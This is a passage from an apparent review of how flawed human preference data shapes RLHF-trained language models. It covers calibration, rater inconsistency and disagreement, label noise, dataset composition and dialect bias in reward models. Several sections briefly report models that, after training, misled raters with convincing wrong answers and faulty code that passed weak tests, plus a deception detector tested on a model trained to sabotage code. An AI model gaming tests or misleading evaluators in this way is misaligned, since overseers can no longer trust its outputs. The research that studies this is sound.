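Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right, or 70%. It states 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right, or 60%. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points. If training makes it state 90% confidence every time and it still gets 65 right, the error rises to 25 points. Accuracy has not changed, but users can no longer use the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

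Preference training can damage calibration because it removes an incentive for accurate probabilities. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually comes next. If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it confidence c, the average loss is

−p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = p. If raters or a reward model prefer confident answers regardless of accuracy, the reward is highest at c = 100%, whatever the value of p.

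In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers that express more confidence. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score of 7–10 to one and 0–3 to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident version, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as one of the earlier studies that found overconfidence after RLHF.

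Their evidence about the effect on a policy is more mixed. In two pairs of public models, the versions trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. But when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model themselves, ordinary PPO reduced its calibration error in nine of twelve tests, although they write that calibration generally got worse. The error fell partly because accuracy usually improved, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same.

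The bias also had little chance to affect confidence scores in ordinary PPO, because the training prompts included no request for them. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included one. The next table shows the Llama model's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, when it reasoned before answering.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
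|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.0% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary PPO | 73.6% | 17.7% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 71.9% | 26.5% |
| The same, with a corrected reward | 71.9% | 11.7% |

If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% before PPO to 98% after training with requests for confidence. This comparison comes closer to testing the reward model's bias directly, and the increase is consistent with that bias.

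The corrected reward is

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its statement of confidence, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. The correction compares confidence with the reward model's opinion of the answer, so it can still reward confidence in a wrong answer that the reward model finds convincing. On school mathematics problems that the model answered without reasoning, it was right only about 10% of the time, and its calibration error remained at 80%.

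Studies from 2025 also found poor calibration when they measured confidence in other ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence from the probabilities that a model gives to answers with different meanings, rather than from what the model says about its confidence. Of the three versions of Mistral-7B it compared, the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only to imitate sample answers were better calibrated.

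*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o. For a version of Llama 3.1 trained with imitation and DPO, the error was 25.2% on medical exam questions. Adjusting their confidence using a model that had only been pretrained reduced these errors to 7.0% and 5.4%, without any correct answers to learn from. This suggests that pretrained models contain useful information about uncertainty that their confidence no longer reflects after further training. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. Overconfidence can also appear after a length penalty, so preference data is not the only possible cause.

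### More time, experts and tools

An obvious objection to Wen and colleagues' study is that three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage and check an argument about it. With more time, people can do the task. The correct answers in QuALITY come from the judgments of several people who had no time limit. Hosking and colleagues likewise found several times as many errors as their crowdworkers did.

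More careful judgment is expensive, however, and preference training needs tens of thousands of comparisons. Wen and colleagues also point out that many people who give feedback online are untrained and spend only about a minute on it. Their own raters had experience and a financial incentive to be right, but the study did not compare raters with different levels of skill, so it can't show how much expertise would help.

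Tools do not automatically solve the problem either. The programming raters could run the code, yet they accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. A better tool might generate harder tests. Other proposals break a task into smaller parts, have a model criticise the answer, or have two models argue opposite sides. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that finds obvious mistakes may miss the ones that remain after training.

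Chandna and colleagues note that judges in earlier debate experiments had also not seen the whole story, but had extra aids to assess the arguments. One was a tool that checked whether quotations appeared in the text. This would expose invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The two kinds of model may differ internally, since only the first was trained to produce errors on purpose.

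### Rewards from checked answers

When a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward given only when the model chose the right answer to a reading question or wrote a program that passed all the official tests. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the original training. On the programming task, the raters' confidence also became better calibrated.

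The same problem can arise with an automatic check, without a human rater or a reward model, if the tests cover too little of what makes a program correct. The original programming reward used only two easy tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

Checking the final answer also doesn't measure the explanation. In the reading task, the arguments did not become more convincing, and raters often said they were unsure. Their uncertainty is safer than false confidence, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know why an answer is right. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also doesn't encourage a model to admit doubt, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

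Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. A program can test a sorting function, but it cannot check whether advice about a family dispute is wise or whether a summary left out the most important point. Amazon's recipe used a model to judge this kind of open-ended work, and such a judge can also rate a convincing wrong answer as correct.

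## Raters who contradict themselves and one another

Raters can give conflicting verdicts even on answers they have time to check. OpenAI's contractors often disagreed with one another, and so did raters in later datasets. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined results. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

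If answer A gets 70% of the votes against answer B, the split can have several causes. The raters may all prefer A but vote for B by mistake 30% of the time, because they misread the question or click the wrong button. They may have no settled view and vote based on whatever catches their attention, which leads them to pick A 70% of the time. Or they may consistently disagree, with 70% always preferring A and 30% always preferring B.

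If each person votes once, the records look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would reveal stable disagreement, because everyone would repeat their vote. If theSplit came from slips or unstable judgments, only 58% would (0.7² + 0.3²). Telling those two apart takes a further test. More time and clearer instructions should reduce slips, while an unstable judgment may change with the wording of the question.

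### One rater, two similar questions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters' responses reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. Few preference datasets include the same question twice for one rater, so the researchers looked for near-repeats in two datasets where this was possible. Raters scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms.

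The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction. They paired two prompts from the same rater if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the changes in raters' scores.

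| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's rate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions to conclude that inconsistency is normal among raters and not confined to a few careless ones. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion to report. In other cases, people construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate".

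### Is a different score a contradiction?

Many of the pairs are not similar enough to support this conclusion. The search matched prompts, so it could pair two different answers to the same question. A PRISM rater who scored the outdated answer about South Africa's president low and the correct one high could therefore count as inconsistent. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

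The PRISM rate is uncertain. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 64 times as many as in the main results, and classifies 54.9% of them as inconsistent. The median rater's rate of 56.4% fits the appendix's 54.9% much better than the table's 19.9%.

In the larger count, the inconsistency rate also hardly depends on how similar the prompts are. It is 54.8% for pairs with the maximum similarity of 1, and 51% for the 8,808 looser matches added by lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. If the test mainly detected contradictions, large score differences should be rarer between identical prompts than between loosely related ones. The test may largely measure how widely people's scores vary in general.

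All 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. One of the researchers judged three of the prompt pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. For example, a request for pupils' personal details was paired with a question about how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected a sensible person to do.

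### Repeated and reworded questions

The 44 PRISM cases with the same prompt, answer and model are better evidence. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. A constructed preference may explain why one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time. The rater could have seen the answer as either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, including one where a response that only repeated the user's question received 47 points once and 1 point another time. In the last case, they thought the rater had a genuine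 but unsettled view.

We can't tell from these cases how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The context also wasn't always the same. PRISM's raters scored answers within conversations, so "You're welcome" may have received 100 points after useful advice and 50 after poor advice. The labels also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to prefer one score to another. This is partly why they labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

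PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked the same thing in different words. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Only 5% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points between two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% did between two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first of those requests 100 and the second 0.

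Differences of this size don't always shift the average score. On a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out and the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, the first version averaged 80 and the second 65, so the wording moved many people in the same direction. Raters may have thought the first version, which mentioned ignoring alarms, really was more dangerous.

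### Consistency and judgments of harm

Inconsistency matters more for safety if it shifts judgments of harm in one direction. To test this with a different measure, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their scores had some structure.

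Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than other raters' scores. The researchers also simulated five-rater votes, treating a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two groups of raters, so if the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. If the 18.6% combines these counts, removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

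The measure may also penalise careful judgment. Prompts about the same theme can range from mild to severe, so a rater who distinguishes between them will tend to have a higher ratio than one who scores them all close to 100. Selecting raters by this measure makes the labels stricter, but the result doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs on which raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted likely reasons for the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

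| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Three less common reasons for disagreement also concerned refusals. In a typical disagreement over length, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, but many individuals don't.

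The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the answers without asking the raters. They also had no repeated votes, so some apparent differences of taste could reflect unstable judgments.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers was no better than guessing at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured how often a randomly chosen pair with split votes had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, where guessing would give 50%. Every standard reward model they tested scored between 40% and 49%, including those trained on every vote instead of only the majority's choice.

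A language model acting as judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed, about the same as the 73.1% where they agreed. Training on rewards that don't reflect disagreement can therefore push a policy as hard towards one side of a disputed choice as towards an answer that almost everyone prefers.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Random slips weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose A would win 80% of comparisons if nobody made a mistake, but 20% of all labels are then flipped at random. A now wins

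0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The score gap between the answers (the log-odds of A winning) falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The next table shows what happens with more errors. Its last column gives the number of votes at which A's expected lead over an even split equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

| Labels flipped | A wins | Score gap | Votes needed |
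|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 7 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 27 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 274 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 1,107 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

More data can make up for random errors as long as they affect fewer than half the labels, although the amount needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches half. The errors also shrink large gaps between answers' reward scores proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, an answer that should lose 99% of comparisons loses only 79% in the data, so the reward model greatly underestimates how bad it is.

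One-sided errors have a different effect. Suppose the better answer should again win 80% of the time, and the worse answer is longer in half of the pairs. Raters make no mistakes when the better answer is longer, but flip 40% of the labels when the worse answer is longer. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the better answer now wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 56% of the time when the worse answer is longer.

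A reward model that gives q points for being the better answer and w points for being the longer one can fit both groups exactly:

q + w = 1.39 and q − w = 0.24.

The solution is q = 0.81 and w = 0.57. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose the longer of two equally good answers 64% of the time. A million more comparisons with the same errors would only bring the estimate of w closer to 0.57.

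### Training on wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong preference labels affect the model trained on them. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and created preference data in which 5% to 50% of the labels were wrong. They used DPO to train one 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and another to continue conversations, and measured how often each trained model's answers scored higher than those of the model it started from.

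As the arithmetic above would suggest, training tolerated moderate noise, but the harm grew faster as the share of wrong labels approached half. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time, but with 50% wrong, training made it slightly worse.

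The researchers tried three kinds of error: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when the answers were close in quality, and adding random errors to the scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage. None consistently favoured a surface feature, so the experiment did not test whether training tolerates one-sided errors. In the earlier experiment with lists, a small share of biased pairs was enough to distort the reward model.

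The experiment helps explain why developers can get useful models from noisy data. According to the same paper, 20–40% of the preference pairs used in practice disagree with a more trusted judgment, such as an expert's. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste. The experiment's policies were small by today's standards, and a reward model judged the results in place of people.

### When working conditions affect many raters

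Many raters work under the same conditions, so their errors can also lean in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. They predict that strained raters would favour answers that acknowledge emotions immediately, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice.

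The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data. Its evidence about stress comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material, often for the same kinds of contractors that supply preference raters. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain has changed any particular model's training data.

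By the paper's arithmetic, if strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. An even choice becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's score. Adding more raters would average out independent variations in mood that are as likely to favour one answer as the other, but it would not remove this shift.

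Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If n raters work in a group and their judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of raters divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

If 1,000 raters are divided into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, since researchers have not measured the correlation among preference raters.

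Testing directly whether fatigue or distress changes raters' preferences would require each rater's votes over time, along with their working hours and recent tasks. It would count against the idea if preferences stayed the same as raters saw more distressing material, after accounting for changes in topics and instructions. The proposed pilot instead compares three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts. It could show whether emotional style changes between training stages, but not whether tired or distressed raters caused the change. GPT-4o judged the new comparisons for Tulu 3's preference training, so the pilot can't measure how strain affects human raters.

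### Repeats, soft labels and filters

Repeating questions is the most direct way to measure how stable raters' judgments are. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At $0.50 a rating, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job would add $250 to its $5,000 cost. Testing different wordings as well would raise the extra cost to an estimated 15–25%. A full study, with retests after a week or two and interviews, would add at least 50%. They also suggest letting raters answer "unsure", so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

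Collecting votes from several people reduces errors but costs more. If everyone has the same preference and 20% of labels are random errors, the majority of three raters is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. When people consistently disagree, however, taking the majority vote discards information. If 70% of people prefer A, recording only that A won leaves the other 30% out of the reward model's training data.

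A soft label keeps the proportion. Training then minimises

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)),

where d is A's score minus B's and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The minimum is at d = 0.85, the gap that predicts a 70% win rate. With only the majority label, the loss −ln σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the scores further apart. But four or five votes give only a rough estimate of the proportion, and a soft label of 70% still does not reveal whether people disagree or are individually undecided.

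Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict each answer's average score and how much raters' opinions vary. They count a gap of at least 1.5 points between two answers as a strong preference. If answer A leads answer B by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of raters strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give both pairs of answers the same scores.

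This reward model predicted individual votes about as accurately as standard reward models did. When tested on recognising split votes, it scored 62% for MultiPref and 58% for HelpSteer2, better than guessing but far from reliable. Developers could use its estimates to set disputed pairs aside, or handle them differently, without paying several people to judge every pair.

Changing the training settings is a weaker remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty generally did not reduce the harm from wrong labels and sometimes made the results worse. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also hurt performance. Filtering the data by confidence helped with some kinds of noise.

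Filtering can also remove people whose views are genuine but uncommon. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000. Excluding raters who often disagree with the majority removes consistent dissenters as well as careless workers. This makes the remaining labels look more reliable than they are and hides differences between groups with different values.

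Selecting raters for self-consistency is fairer to consistent dissenters, but it does not remove bias. A rater who always chooses the longer answer would pass every repeat test, as would one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developers mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight as an alternative to excluding them, but have not tested whether either approach produces a better reward model.

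## Whose judgments are collected

Even careful, consistent raters can give a model a narrow idea of what people want if they all come from a few groups or if the answers they compare differ in only a few ways. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding out what a preference dataset contains without deciding in advance which features to look for. They applied it to seven public datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and votes on Reddit comments.

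### Turning pairs of answers into readable features

An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's shows how the two differ, but not in a form people can read. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the difference into 32 numbers and then approximately reconstructs it from them. The network can use only about four of the 32 for a typical pair, so its reconstructions are most accurate when each number represents a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

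To name a feature, the researchers had GPT-5 describe how the answers differed in five pairs with high values. A smaller version of GPT-5 then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results correlated with the feature's values. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

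The features miss part of what raters respond to. They predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while reward models trained on the full text averaged 0.77. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The estimates are also correlations, so a feature that often appears in losing answers may not be the reason raters rejected them.

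### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature if the two answers in some pairs differ in that feature. Raters express the preference if the feature helps predict which answer they choose. If both answers to every question reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, adding more raters won't show which values they prefer.

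*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an attempt to widen the range of raters by recruiting 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many places, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. The raters received no definition of a good answer, and each rating was linked to a profile of the person who gave it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that widens the range of answers as well. The paper argues that existing ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences.

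PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values, but gave them different kinds of answers to choose between. PRISM's answers came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. On abortion or religion, for example, one answer might give substantial information while another is a refusal. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with "diverse values". These answers are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer optimism instead of criticism.

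PRISM's varied raters can therefore tell a developer a lot about refusals, but less about which values an answer should reflect. Developers can check for such gaps before paying for any ratings, because they need only the answers to find which features differ between them.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The next table lists some preferences raters expressed. The last column shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, when an answer has the feature.

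| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
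| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The researchers compared the datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while raters for HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to vote against them. Reddit users also favoured critical answers that stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

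The kinds of people who voted can't fully explain these contrasts, because they were also judging different things. Reddit users judged comments written by other people, often in forums where jokes are welcome, whereas Anthropic asked its raters to judge how helpful or harmless a chatbot's replies were. But developers often mix such datasets, and a single reward model then has to fit conflicting votes with no information about where each came from.

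The sustainability result shows how easily a developer could misread a preference. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to penalise environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

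### Reversing votes against refusals

Refusals affected votes in Chatbot Arena more than any other feature the method found. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were responses to toxic requests. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer, which often contained the toxic content.

The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models give the best answer the highest score, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers report this as a 37% improvement in safety, but it is a gain of 37 percentage points. The original reward model had therefore systematically scored unsafe answers above safe ones, and the corrected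 one still got more than half the questions wrong. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change. The researchers did not use either reward model to train a chatbot, so they did not measure how much safer one would become.

Relabelling replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers'. This is easy to defend when a user wants help with a crime, but harder to defend in other cases. In one of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the user asked for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. Some people would reasonably prefer the interview to a refusal.

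The choice also affects which models look best. After the same relabelling, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points on Arena's scale. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Chat models and their base models

The preferences in a dataset do not show how the resulting model will serve different users. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by testing nine models from successive stages of training. Two were base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. Four were chat models built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr. The other three were intermediate versions of Tülu, Starling and Zephyr, trained to imitate sample answers but not yet trained on preferences.

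Of the four chat models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human raters. The others learned from GPT-4's comparisons, so their results provide little direct evidence about the effect of choosing one group of people over another.

The researchers tested dialects with transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. One player described a secret word without using certain words, and the model had to guess it from the conversation. The base models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed little between dialects. Training on sample answers improved accuracy for all three dialects, but by different amounts. The table shows the gains in percentage points for two versions of Mistral. OpenChat is the intermediate version of Starling, and Mistral SFT that of Zephyr.

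| Model after imitation | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to 17.1. Most of this gap appeared before any preference data was used. Preference training gave Zephyr a further significant gain on American English, but Starling's changes were not significant. The base models' similar performance across dialects is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because they failed more than 90% of the time in every dialect, which left little room for a difference to appear.

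Models often did better in other languages after training, even though their developers had aimed to produce English-language assistants. On a reading test in nine languages, most models improved in most languages, and none became significantly worse in any. On a second test, which involved finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models lost accuracy in Bengali.

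Ryan and colleagues trace these differences to the sample answers. About 13% of Tülu's were in languages other than English, apparently by accident, while 99.9% of Zephyr's were in English. Tülu's included only 71 examples in Bengali, and Zephyr's included none.

For opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible reply with the proportions in each country, using

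similarity = 1 − ½ KL(model ‖ midpoint) − ½ KL(country ‖ midpoint),

where the midpoint is the average of the two distributions. Similarity is 1 when the model's distribution matches the country's and falls as they part. Llama 2 was 0.3 percentage points more similar to the United States than to Jordan, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points more similar. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Before training, the model had been closer to Nigeria than to the United States by 2.5 points, but afterwards it was closer to the United States by 3.5. Germany's and Australia's positions relative to the United States did not change significantly. The other chat models showed similar trends, although they had learned from GPT-4's comparisons. Meta did not release Llama 2 Chat's intermediate version, so we can't tell whether human raters or sample answers caused its shift.

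### A reward model's favourite countries

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. For about 20 countries in Gallup polls, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in 2017 and at 0.85 with those in 2023.

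Starling, the policy trained against this reward model, did not adopt its ranking of countries. Starling's ranking closely matched those of Mistral, its base model, and other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues think this is because preference training included few or no questions about countries, so the reward model's scores for countries never influenced the policy. Shapira and colleagues' theorem likewise describes changes only on the prompts used in training. A biased reward model is therefore a warning about what a policy could learn, but developers have to test the policy itself to see whether it learned the bias.

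### Reward models and dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and used sets of rules to translate the questions and answers into this dialect. Every reward model became less accurate at choosing the better answer, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

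Small changes in wording could affect safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt and answers were translated, so that the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred an answer that gave a PIN.

All 17 reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers translated into African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language. But on text that people had written, mostly on Twitter, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two had no significant preference. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of translations made with one set of rules at only about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may partly have penalised awkward writing. The tweets are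 also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts and did not resemble chatbot answers.

A newer study found smaller and less consistent preferences. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in both dialects, each time with the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently on average, but all the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Mainstream English scored higher on problems about algorithms, while African American Language scored higher on logic and planning problems.

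Yang changed only the question's dialect, which limits how these gaps could affect a policy. Only differences between the scores of answers to the same question affect training, so a dialect that lowers scores matters only if it lowers some answers' scores more than others. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test comes closer to measuring this uneven effect.

Yang also found dialect gaps before preference training. All nine base models tested had more difficulty predicting text in African American Language than in the mainstream version. The average gap was 0.56 units of log-probability, so a typical token was about 1.75 times as probable in the mainstream version. Yang trained no models and cannot say what caused each gap, but recruiting more varied raters would not be enough to remove a difference that already exists in the base model.

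### One reward for people who disagree

Training a single reward model on preference data loses information, even if the raters come from all over the world. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens to differences between raters in that case. The paper defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they followed.

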